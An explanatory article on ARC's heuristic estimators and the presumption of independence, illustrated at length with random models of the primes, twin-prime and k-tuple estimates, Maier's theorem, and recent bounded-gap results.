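# Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

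## What is a heuristic estimator, and what does it mean to presume independence?

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. The arguments need not be proofs, and a further argument can change the guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the concept in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. They proposed it as a goal that would make precise a style of reasoning mathematicians and physicists have long used informally. Nobody has yet built an estimator that handles mathematical quantities in general.

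A typical case is estimating how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. By the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, about one in a billion integers of that size is prime. The interval holds a trillion integers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, remark that one can be quite confident the true count lies between 500 and 2,000, although proving even those loose bounds may require a brute-force computation far too large to carry out. The confidence comes from a general fact about primes and the assumption that nothing special happens in this interval.

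### Expectation, covariance and the default guess

The expectation of an uncertain quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a fair die it is 3.5. The expectation of a product obeys an exact identity:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when high values of X tend to accompany high values of Y, and negative when high values of one tend to accompany low values of the other. If X and Y are independent, meaning that the value of either gives no information about the other, the covariance is zero.

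If X and Y are the rolls of two separate dice, they are independent, so their product averages 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. If Y is instead the face on the underside of the first die, Y always equals 7 − X, and the product averages 9.33. If Y is a copy of X, the product averages 15.17. X and Y each have a mean of 3.5 in all three cases, so the means alone do not determine the product's average.

Under the presumption of independence, when we don't know how X and Y are related, we assume their covariance is zero and estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. Similarly, we estimate the probability that two events both occur by multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues argue that someone who must give an estimate has no more reason to expect a positive correlation than a negative one. This justifies independence only as a default. The rule also doesn't cover cases where we have partial information,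 such as knowing how three quantities interact in pairs but not all together. Christiano and colleagues regard extending the rule to such cases as the main difficulty of the project.

Christiano and colleagues quote two versions of the rule, and adopt them unchanged, from the mathematician Terence Tao's 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory. Tao's "basic heuristic" is to expect events with "no obvious reason to be strongly correlated to each other" to behave as if they were independent. His "advanced heuristic" is for events with some obvious correlation but no further ones suspected. It is to expect them to behave as if they were conditionally independent, meaning independent once one has allowed for whatever causes the known correlation.

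An estimate of the number of completed Sudoku grids illustrates both ideas. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) credits it to Mark Xu. A completed grid has the digits 1 to 9 once each in every row, column and three-by-three box. There are 9^81 ways to fill the 81 cells, and a random filling gets any one row, column or box right with probability 9!/9^9, a little under 0.1%. The basic heuristic is to multiply 9^81 by all 27 of these probabilities, which gives 0.00003 valid grids, a plainly wrong answer. A better estimate starts from the 9!^9 fillings in which every box is already right and treats the rows and columns as independent given that fact, which gives about 15,000.

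The true number is about 7 × 10^21, so large correlations remain. One arises where three complete boxes stand side by side. Three rows run through them, and if two of those rows are complete, the third must be as well, but the calculation gave it a probability of about 0.3%. This error occurs six times, three times for rows and three times for columns, and removing the six factors raises the estimate to about 3 × 10^19. The method is supposed to proceed in this way, with each relationship that someone notices replacing one presumption of independence while the rest stay in place.

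### An estimator compared with a proof verifier

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof verifier, an efficient program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof. The verifier reports that the statement is proved, that it is disproved, or that the proof is invalid. An invalid proof doesn't show whether the statement is true.

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π = {π₁, …, πₘ} and returns a numerical estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). The G stands for "guesser". Christiano and colleagues adopted it in 2024 to replace a symbol that looked like an expectation, because an estimate resembles an expected value but isn't one. For a yes-or-no statement, Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the estimate is a probability.

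Neither a heuristic estimator nor a proof verifier searches for arguments of its own, and an estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments that went into it. But an estimator always outputs a number, even when it is given no arguments, as in G(Y | ∅). It must also accept several arguments at once. A verifier needs only one valid proof, but a heuristic argument is defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn it. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine the two into a single best guess.

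A heuristic estimator offers a weaker guarantee than a sound proof verifier, which never accepts a proof of a false statement. Wu points out that someone may be able to make an estimator's output badly wrong by choosing arguments selectively.

The definition excludes very little. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that satisfies it but that they consider extremely unreasonable. This estimator accepts only proofs that Y lies between two bounds, and it returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Suppose A and B each equal 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint rule gives ½ for A, for B and for their product AB, since all anyone can prove about AB is that it is also 0 or 1. Presuming that A and B are independent gives ½ × ½ = ¼ for AB instead.

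### A worked example: digits of square roots

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the behaviour they want with a sum of digits. Write out the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120, take the sixth digit after the decimal point of each, and let Y be the sum of these twenty digits. Before computing any roots, one has no reason to favour any digit from 0 to 9. Each therefore has an expected value of 4.5, and G(Y | ∅) = 20 × 4.5 = 90. (Strictly, an estimator would probably need a short argument even for this, showing that the sum has twenty terms and that each deserves a guess of 4.5.)

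The digits are fixed, not random, and the figure of 4.5 describes what an observer knows about them. Similarly, someone who has not seen how a tossed coin landed gives heads a probability of one half, and changes it to 0 or 1 after looking.

Now supply an argument π₁₀₁, which shows that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 by checking that 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876². One term stops being a guess, and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Further arguments of the same kind replace the other guesses in turn:

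| Roots whose digit is proved | Sum of proved digits | Terms still at 4.5 | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 19 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| √101 to √104 | 19 | 16 | 91 |
| √101 to √107 | 19 | 13 | 77.5 |
| all twenty | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The last estimate is exact, but the estimate sometimes moves away from the truth before then, including at the first step. An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. For example, a calculation showing only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 would leave 5, 6, 7 and 8 as possible sixth digits. Their average is 6.5, so the estimate of the sum would be 92.

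A heuristic estimator presumes independence when it leaves an estimate unchanged because no argument connects it to what has been proved. For example, after a proof that one digit is 5, the guess for the neighbouring digit is still 4.5. For a product, presuming independence means multiplying the estimates of the factors. The default guess for the sixth digit of √101 times the sixth digit of √102 is therefore 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and the true value is 5 × 4 = 20.

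### Chance and defeasibility

The opening guess of 90 was off by 12, but the reasoning was sound. If the twenty digits were random and independent, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 12.8, so an error of 12 is ordinary. Christiano and colleagues call this source of uncertainty "chance". They distinguish it from "defeasibility", the possibility that someone will later notice a relationship that changes the calculation.

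Their example of the second is the number of pairs of consecutive integers, x and x + 1, that are both prime. A random integer up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Presuming independence, both members of a pair are prime with probability 1/(ln N)², which makes for about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. That number grows without limit. Treat the different pairs as independent of one another too, and the probability that there are infinitely many comes out at 1. Yet one of any two consecutive integers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. An estimate of 100% was completely wrong. (The same steps applied to twin primes, which differ by 2, run into no such obstacle.)

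So a probability of 1 from an estimator is weaker than certainty. It is calculated as if the arguments so far had captured every relationship that matters, with no allowance for a missed one. Christiano and colleagues say that the estimates need not be calibrated, so claims given a probability of 90% need not turn out true nine times in ten. Anyone who wanted to bet on a heuristic estimate would have to judge separately how likely an overlooked connection is. It can reasonably be judged less likely in a well-studied area, such as the distribution of primes, than for a question nobody has examined.

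### Deductive and inductive estimates

Random sampling also satisfies the definition of a heuristic estimator. Let C be a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of logical operations that turns n input bits into one output bit, and let Y be the fraction of inputs for which the output is 1. One could estimate Y by running C on 1,000 random inputs and averaging the outputs. If all 1,000 outputs are 1, that is strong evidence that Y is close to 1. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because an overlooked relationship can't invalidate it. But they object that sampling gives no indication of why the circuit outputs 1. It would give the same estimate for a copy of the circuit that had been cryptographically scrambled to hide its workings.

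They call sampling inductive and look instead for deductive estimates, which are derived from the definition of a quantity without extrapolating from observed cases. A circuit's definition determines structural facts about it, which in turn determine its outputs, and deduction follows that order. Someone who samples starts from some of the outputs, infers that an unidentified structural fact must explain them, and uses that inference to predict the rest. Checking the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) for all even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 and concluding that it probably holds for the rest is inductive in Wu's sense, while arguing for it from the density of the primes is deductive.

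Sampling differs from heuristic estimation even when it uses no random numbers. Christiano and colleagues describe a sampler that evaluates the circuit at inputs produced by a fixed, complicated function whose outputs look random. Theorists strongly believe that suitable functions exist. If they do, the procedure is deterministic and its average still converges to the right answer for every circuit. But it explains no more than random sampling does, because it still treats a few observed outputs as representative of the others.

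Wu illustrates the contrast with numbers. Suppose the default estimate of a circuit's average output is ½, and an argument then shows that the circuit outputs 1 on 100 particular inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A deductive estimator corrects those 100 cases and leaves every other input at ½, because nothing in the argument links the other inputs to those 100. If the circuit has 20 input bits, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the new estimate is about 0.50005.

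Nobody proposes this as a rule for what to believe, and it would be a perverse one. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to need both kinds of inference. They isolate the deductive part because they think it is simpler and less studied, and because they want an explanation as well as a number. For the square-root digits, not extrapolating from the digits seen so far happens to give a better estimate. The first seven add up to 19, so simple extrapolation would put the total for all twenty at about 54. The deductive estimate at that point is 77.5, and the true total is 78.

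Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Wu can define the distinction exactly, and some cases are awkward. For example, Christiano and colleagues count running a circuit on every possible input as deductive, but they consider it a bad explanation because it replaces one unexplained fact with a huge number of them.

### Why ARC wants an estimator

ARC is interested in neural networks, which developers understand mainly by running them on examples. This method works badly for rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a catastrophic output that occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10^-18, so detecting the output by sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply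 the results. The explanations an estimator used would not have to be intelligible to people, and they would not have to be proofs, which ARC considers out of reach for large networks. In *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's executive director estimated a chance of about 10% that it would achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

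## How do random models of the primes make predictions?

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér suggested treating the primes as if a series of coin tosses had produced them. In his model, a random set includes each integer n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. This probability matches the density of the actual primes near n. Around one billion, for example, ln n is about 20.7, so the set includes roughly one integer in 21. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2023) uses the Cramér model as its starting point.

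To predict how often something happens among the primes, one works out how often it happens in the random set and presumes that the frequency is the same. This helps because independent coin tosses determine the random set, so one can often calculate the frequency exactly using probability theory.

### Twin primes in the Cramér model

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. The random set contains both n and n + 2 with probability 1/ln n × 1/ln(n + 2), which is nearly 1/ln²n. Adding this up over every n up to N gives the expected number of twin pairs. Replacing each ln n with ln N simplifies the sum to N/ln²N, but this underestimates the sum because primes are more common among smaller integers. For N = 10^9, the simplified formula gives 2.33 million pairs and the full sum gives 2.59 million.

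Both versions grow without limit as N grows, and the random set provably contains infinitely many twin pairs with probability 1. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that the actual primes also contain infinitely many.

Cramér was interested in the largest gaps between primes. The probability that the random set includes none of the c·ln²N integers following N is about (1 − 1/ln N) raised to the power c·ln²N, or roughly N^(−c). The sum of N^(−c) over all N is finite when c is above 1 and infinite when c is 1 or less. So gaps longer than c·ln²N keep occurring for any c below 1 and eventually stop for any c above 1. Kevin Ford's lecture slides, *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I*, give Cramér's theorem in this form, along with the conjecture that the actual primes behave the same way. Number theorists now doubt the exact constant in that conjecture.

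Proven bounds are much weaker than this prediction. Cramér showed that the Riemann hypothesis would limit the gaps near x to a constant multiple of √x ln x. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that mathematics done with AI has settled the hypothesis, which would make that limit a theorem. Near 10^18, √x ln x is about 41 billion, while ln²x is about 1,700.

The model can also be badly wrong. It gives practically the same estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1 as for twin primes, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair. This happens because the model is based only on the density of the primes, so about half the members of its random set are even, while every prime except 2 is odd. The same omission makes the estimate for twin primes too low. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random integer.

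### Correcting the estimate one prime at a time

The correction for evenness extends to every other prime. Take a prime p and divide n by it. The p possible remainders are equally common. A remainder of 0 means that p divides n, and one other remainder (for p = 3 it is 1) means that p divides n + 2. Either one rules out a twin pair, apart from the rare cases in which n or n + 2 is p itself. Let ν(p) be the number of these forbidden remainders. Then p divides neither n nor n + 2 with probability 1 − ν(p)/p. For two unrelated integers the corresponding probability is (1 − 1/p)². The correction for p is the first probability divided by the second:

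(1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

| p | Forbidden remainders of n | Chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 | Same chance for two unrelated integers | Correction factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0, 3 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 0, 5 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 0, 9 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.354 |

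Only the prime 2 raises the estimate. For every odd prime p, the factor is 1 − 1/(p − 1)², which is below 1. These factors approach 1 so quickly that the product over all primes converges to about 1.3203. This equals 2C₂, where C₂ ≈ 0.6602 is the twin prime constant. The corrected estimate is therefore about 1.32 times the Cramér estimate.

For consecutive integers the same formula gives the right answer. Their forbidden remainders for p = 2 are 0 and 1, which are the only remainders there are. So ν(2) = 2, the factor is 0, and the estimate drops from infinitely many pairs to none. (The formula describes the long run, so it misses the single pair 2 and 3.)

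The correction is a ratio because multiplying together the chances of avoiding each prime gives the wrong probability. Ekedahl tries this for a single integer in *Prime number heuristics*. An integer n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it, and treating divisibility by different primes as independent gives a probability of about 1.12/ln n. This is about 12% higher than the 1/ln n given by the prime number theorem. Multiplying over all the primes up to n instead gives about 0.56/ln n, which is far too low. Christiano and colleagues do get 1/ln n from a product of this kind, but by solving for a density of primes consistent with the product rather than using the actual primes.

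Ekedahl attributes the 12% error to the ends of intervals. An interval of integers rarely divides into whole blocks of length p, so the share of multiples of p in it differs slightly from 1/p. The difference is negligible for small primes but not for those near √n. Ekedahl assumes that it changes the estimates for a twin pair and for two unrelated integers by the same factor, so it cancels in their ratio. The prime number theorem then gives the correct probability for the unrelated integers, 1/ln²N.

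### Why this is conditional independence

The corrected estimate applies Tao's "advanced heuristic", which presumes independence only after accounting for a known cause of correlation. Here that cause is the remainders when n is divided by small primes, which affect both whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime.

The calculation is short if it accounts only for divisibility by 2 and 3, which depends on the remainder of n on division by 6. Every prime above 3 has remainder 1 or 5. A third of all integers have these remainders, so an integer with one of them is prime with probability 3/ln N, three times the average. Both n and n + 2 have one of these remainders only when n has remainder 5 and n + 2 has remainder 1. In that case, the presumption of independence gives a probability of (3/ln N)² = 9/ln²N that both are prime. One integer in six has remainder 5, so the overall probability is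 9/6 = 1.5 times 1/ln²N, which agrees with the table's running product after p = 3.

The same procedure works for 2, 3 and 5 together, using remainders on division by 30, and for any longer list of primes. For a fixed list, the share of integers with each combination of remainders is exact. New information could overturn the final multiplication, which presumes that nothing else connects the primality of n with that of n + 2.

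### Predictions against the count

There are exactly 3,424,506 twin prime pairs below 10^9. The estimates compare with it as follows:

| Estimate for N = 10^9 | Twin prime pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| N/ln²N | 2,328,540 | −32% |
| Sum of 1/ln²n up to N | 2,594,294 | −24% |
| 1.3203 × N/ln²N | 3,074,426 | −10% |
| 1.3203 × the sum | 3,425,308 | +0.02% |

The last estimate is too high by 802. If each pair occurred by chance with the corrected probability, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1,850, so an error of 802 is unremarkable. The uncorrected sum is too low by 830,212, which is more than 500 of its own standard deviations. An error that large could not be due to chance, so even someone who had never thought about remainders could infer that the estimate had left out a relationship.

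The agreement continues for much larger numbers. Below 10^18 there are 808,675,888,577,436 twin prime pairs. The corrected sum is too high by about 13 million, or one part in 60 million, which is less than the standard deviation of about 28 million at that size. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, concludes from such computations that Cramér's model, with the correction, describes twin primes better than the model describes the primes themselves. Brent attributes the difference to the link between the primes and the Riemann zeta function.

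These counts are inductive evidence. The factor of 1.3203 comes only from the definition of a prime and the prime number theorem, and nobody adjusted it to fit the data, so the match is a fair test of the reasoning.

### The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture

The British mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the corrected formula in 1923, thirteen years before Cramér's model, as part of a conjecture about patterns of any length. Let H = {h₁, …, h_k} be a set of k distinct integers, and let ν(p) now be the number of different remainders that its members leave on division by p. The k-tuples conjecture, as Ford (2020), in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*, writes it, is that the number of n up to x for which n + h₁, …, n + h_k are all prime is asymptotically

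S(H) × x/(ln x)^k, where S(H) is the product over all primes p of (1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k

"Asymptotically" means that the true number divided by the formula tends to 1 as x grows (when S(H) isn't zero). Twin primes are the case H = {0, 2}, and other patterns have their own constants:

- For {0, 4} every factor is the same as for twin primes, so pairs of primes 4 apart should be equally common.
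- For {0, 6} both members leave remainder 0 on division by 3. The factor for p = 3 is then 3/2 instead of 3/4, so pairs 6 apart should be twice as common. The prediction below 10^9 is 6.85 million, and to three figures the count is the same.
- For {0, 2, 4} the members leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of the three integers is always a multiple of 3. The constant is 0, and 3, 5, 7 is the only example.
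- For {0, 2, 6} no prime rules the pattern out. The constant is about 2.86, and there should be infinitely many examples, such as 5, 7, 11 and 11, 13, 17.

A set is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one remainder when divided by p. Multiples of p can then fall at positions with a missing remainder, where they don't spoil the pattern. The constant for an admissible set is positive, so the conjecture implies that the pattern occurs infinitely often.

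Similar reasoning applies to the Goldbach conjecture. Writing an even number E as a sum of two primes means finding an n for which n and E − n are both prime. The forbidden remainders of n on division by a prime p are 0 and the remainder of E, and they coincide when p divides E. Even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers of similar size whose other prime factors are similar. The smallest constant for any even number is the twin prime one, 1.32, so the estimate is never much below 1.32 × E/ln²E. Near 4 × 10^18, the limit of the computer search described earlier, that comes to almost 3 × 10^15 representations (counting the two orders separately). A counterexample beyond that limit would be an even number with no representations where the model predicts quadrillions.

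### What mathematicians have proved

For a pattern with a single member, the k-tuples conjecture is the prime number theorem, which was proved in 1896. Nobody has proved it for any admissible pattern with two or more members. The twin prime, Hardy–Littlewood and Goldbach conjectures were still open in autumn 2026, although AI helped to settle a number of other famous problems that year.

Mathematicians have so far proved a weaker statement, that some fixed gap recurs infinitely often. The average gap between primes near n is ln n, which grows without limit, so this is not obvious. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are less than 70,000,000 apart. Improvements followed almost immediately, as *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes. Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, reduced the bound to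 4,680. James Maynard lowered it to 600 with a different method, which Terence Tao found independently, and Polymath refined that method to reach 246 in 2014.

Maynard's method starts from an admissible set of k integers, h₁, …, h_k. For each n between x and 2x, it counts the primes among n + h₁, …, n + h_k, subtracts 1, and multiplies the result by a nonnegative weight. If the sum over all n is positive, at least one n gives two or more primes. With equal weights the sum would be negative for large x, because the average number of primes per n is only about k/ln x. The weights therefore favour those n for which n + h₁, …, n + h_k have few small prime factors.

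Evaluating the total requires knowing how evenly the primes are spread over the possible remainders, for a wide range of divisors. The heuristic argument presumes an even spread. The proof relies on the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which proves this on average for divisors up to nearly √x. Stronger results on the spread would allow a smaller k and hence a smaller gap. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists a bound of 12 under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which extends the even spread to divisors almost as large as x. A generalised form of the conjecture lowers the bound to 6.

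The unconditional record was 246 until August 2026, when several groups, most of them using AI, lowered it within days of one another. Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) proved a bound of 240 by showing that sets of 49 integers are enough, where Polymath had needed 50. In OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, the model GPT-6 Astra proved that every admissible set of 40 integers has infinitely many translates containing at least two primes. One such set runs from 0 to 186, which gives a bound of 186. The same model, prompted by Romyar Sharifi, reached 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026).

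A bound of 182 means that at least one of the 91 even numbers from 2 to 182 occurs infinitely often as a gap between consecutive primes, but the proof doesn't identify which. The conjecture predicts a frequency for each. The difference between theorem and conjecture is greater for patterns with more primes. The proof in *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) requires an admissible set of 3,438 integers to guarantee that infinitely many shifts of the set contain at least three primes, and a set of 197,454 to guarantee at least four. According to the k-tuples conjecture, infinitely many shifts of the larger set consist entirely of primes.

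Lowering the bound to 2 will probably take a different kind of argument. Maynard's method is a sieve, which selects integers by their divisibility by smaller numbers. Sieves on their own can't distinguish integers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, a limitation number theorists call the parity barrier. Lewulis remarks that weights that picked out only primes would require arithmetic information well beyond reach, even for patterns of two. In 1973 Chen Jingrun used a sieve to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes, but nobody has been able to prove this without allowing the products.

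## Where have random models of the primes failed, and how were they repaired?

Correcting for small primes fixed the Cramér model's estimates for twin primes and similar patterns. Other failures took longer to notice, and each came from a false presumption of independence.

### Divisibility by different primes

The oldest of these errors predates the Cramér model. Treating divisibility by each prime up to √x as independent overestimates the density of primes by 12%. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to z is asymptotically e^(−γ)/ln z, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and e^(−γ) ≈ 0.561. Setting z = √x gives 2e^(−γ)/ln x, or about 1.123/ln x, while the true density is asymptotically 1/ln x. Setting z = x gives about 0.561/ln x.

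For example, the product of (1 − 1/p) over primes p up to 10^6 predicts that 40.6 billion of the integers up to 10^12 have no prime factor below 10^6. Only 37.6 billion do, and all of them are primes except 1. The overestimate is 8% for integers up to 10^12 and rises slowly towards 12% as that limit grows.

Divisibility by different small primes is independent. Exactly 8 of any 30 consecutive integers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, as multiplying the probabilities predicts. Independence fails for large primes because their products exceed x. For example, no integer up to 10^12 has three different prime factors above 10^4, yet assuming independence gives every such combination a positive probability. Including primes above √x makes the estimate worse. Any integer from 2 to x with no prime factor up to √x is already prime, but extending the product to x keeps lowering its estimated probability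 of being prime.

Hardy and Littlewood noticed that changing the product's cutoff from √x to x halves the answer, and thought this enough to discredit the argument. Banks, Ford and Tao quote their verdict in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*: "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics." George Pólya later suggested stopping the product at x^0.561, which gives the right density. But divisibility gives no reason to stop there, and the cutoff is justified only by its agreement with the prime number theorem.

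Christiano and colleagues avoid choosing a cutoff by requiring d(x), the unknown density of primes near x, to equal the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p less than x. The logarithm of that product is roughly minus the integral of d(t)/t up to x. Differentiating gives d′(x)/d(x) = −d(x)/x, so the derivative of 1/d(x) is 1/x. Therefore 1/d(x) is ln x plus a constant, and the density is asymptotically 1/ln x.

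The actual primes don't satisfy this equation, since for them the product is only 0.561/ln x. The method still gives the right density because an excess of small primes lowers the product, which makes later primes rarer. The density then gradually returns to 1/ln x, whatever happened at the start.

### Maier's theorem

In the Cramér model, an interval of length y near x contains very nearly y/ln x members of the random set, as long as y is much larger than ln²x. With probability 1 this holds for every such interval once x is large enough. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the primes behave differently. For any fixed exponent A above 1 there is a positive number δ such that:

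- infinitely many intervals from x to x + (ln x)^A contain at least 1 + δ times the expected (ln x)^(A−1) primes, and
- infinitely many contain at most 1 − δ times that number.

When A is above 2, this contradicts the model.

The proof arranges integers in a matrix. Let Q be the product of all primes up to z. Row k contains the y integers from kQ + 1 to kQ + y, where k runs over a long range. The integers in column j all leave remainder j when divided by Q. If j shares a factor with Q, so does every integer in its column, and the column contains no primes. The primes spread almost evenly over the remaining columns, by a version of the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions.

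The number of primes in the grid therefore depends on how many integers from 1 to y have no prime factor up to z. If there are 5% fewer of these than Mertens' product predicts, the grid contains 5% too few primes, and at least one row must be short by 5% or more.

When y = z², the shortfall tends to 11%, which is the Mertens discrepancy again, since 1/1.123 is 0.89. For y = z^u, the ratio of actual to predicted primes moves above and below 1 as u increases, so other choices of u produce rows with more primes than predicted. Q is about e^z and x is a fixed power of Q, so z is proportional to ln x and a row is roughly (ln x)^u long. For a given exponent A, one takes a suitable u above A and cuts the rows into pieces of length (ln x)^A. At least one piece of a row has a proportional excess or shortage as large as the whole row's.

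The Cramér model fails here because it treats each integer's primality as an independent random event. But the same small primes rule out positions throughout an interval, and they rule out an unusual number of positions just after a multiple of Q.

The deviations are small. For exponents of 2 or more, this argument gives an excess of at most about 1%. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026), which relies on predictions for short intervals, notes that Maier's theorem doesn't immediately rule out the hoped-for accuracy but should weaken confidence in the model. The exceptional intervals are also rare. Atle Selberg showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies the Cramér estimate for almost all x, once y is much larger than ln²x. The hypothesis has since been proved, so Selberg's conclusion now holds unconditionally.

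### Sieving before tossing coins

Andrew Granville repaired the model in 1995 by first removing the multiples of small primes. Near x, he removed every integer with a prime factor up to a limit slightly below ln x. He then included each remaining integer in the random set with a probability high enough to keep the overall density at 1/ln x. If he had removed only multiples of 2, 3 and 5, 8 integers in 30 would remain, and each remaining integer n would be included with probability 3.75/ln n. Banks, Ford and Tao state that Granville's random set satisfies the k-tuples conjecture and an analogue of Maier's theorem.

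The same idea improves predictions for much shorter intervals, whose length is comparable to the average gap between primes. If such intervals contain λ primes on average, the Cramér model predicts that a proportion e^(−λ)λ^m/m! of them contain exactly m. This is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. The model does fairly well even though it gives the wrong frequency for almost every individual pattern. *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals* (2026) explains that these errors largely cancel because the Hardy–Littlewood constants average 1 over all patterns of a given size.

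The cancellation is incomplete. Freiberg (2026), in *Biases in the distribution of primes in short intervals*, assumes a strong form of the k-tuples conjecture and derives the next term. For intervals of H integers, the Poisson proportion should be multiplied by

1 − c × ((m − λ)² − m)/(2H), where c = ln H + ln 2π + γ − 1

Independent coin tosses would give the same formula with c = 1. For H = 59, c is about 5.5. Prime counts near the average are therefore more common than independence predicts, and extreme counts are less common. With λ about 3, the variance is 3.0 for the Poisson distribution, 2.8 for independent tosses and 2.2 with the corrected formula.

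Freiberg tested the predictions on every interval of 59 integers starting between 1 and 10^9. The absolute errors in the predicted proportions of intervals containing exactly m primes, summed over all m, were 0.159 for the Poisson distribution, 0.133 for independent tosses and 0.032 for the corrected formula. The corrected formula also did best in the other eight cases. The correction comes from how often pairs of positions survive the sieve together, and a random model that sieves first and then tosses coins reproduces it.

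### The largest gaps

Granville's model also changes the prediction for the longest gap between primes up to x. A gap occurs when every coin toss in an interval fails, so it is more likely where fewer integers have survived the sieve. For y near ln²x, an interval of length y has about 1.123 × y/ln y survivors on average, by Mertens' theorem, but only about y/ln y if it starts just after a multiple of Q, where Q is now the product of the primes used in the sieve. Such intervals are scarce, but there are enough of them for the longest gaps to occur there. This raises the predicted largest gap from Cramér's ln²x to at least 2e^(−γ) ln²x, or about 1.123 ln²x.

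Banks, Ford and Tao replaced the coins with a random sieve. For each prime p, they choose a remainder at random and remove every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by p. To decide whether to keep n, they use only the primes up to about n^0.561, which is Pólya's cutoff and gives the random set the right density. The sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds the actual primes, always uses remainder 0 and stops at √n. The new model satisfies the k-tuples conjecture much more accurately than Granville's, with errors of about √x for small patterns.

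| Set | Source of randomness | Largest gap up to x, divided by ln²x |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's | One coin per integer | Tends to 1 |
| Granville's | One coin per integer that survives small primes | At least 1.123 in the limit |
| Banks, Ford and Tao's | One remainder per prime | At least 1.123 in the limit |
| Actual primes up to 10^18 | None | At most 0.921, apart from gaps after 2, 3 and 7 |

The limit for the last two models might be higher than 1.123, because it depends on an unsolved problem about sieves. Suppose we choose one remainder for each prime up to about √y, then remove from an interval of y integers every number that has the chosen remainder when divided by one of those primes. The problem is to find how few integers can remain. Choosing 0 every time leaves about y/ln y. Number theorists suspect that no other choice leaves substantially fewer, which would make the limit 1.123,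 but they can't prove it.

Banks, Ford and Tao showed that the suspicion would be false if Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function, had "exceptional zeros" very close to 1. The ratio in the table would then have no upper limit for their model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, documents the machine-checked proof from November 2026 that rules out such zeros. The proof removes one way the prediction of 1.123 could fail, but it doesn't solve the sieve problem.

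The record ratio of 0.921 comes from a gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. There, ln²x is about 1,230 and 1.123 ln²x is about 1,381. A formula suggested by J. H. Cadwell, ln x × (ln x − ln ln x), gives 1,105, which is closer than either. Its ratio to ln²x tends to 1, which is consistent with Cramér's constant, but at this size the ln ln x term still lowers the estimate by 10%, about as much as the two constants differ. Computations up to 10^18 therefore can't show whether the constant is 1 or 1.123.

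### Chebyshev's bias

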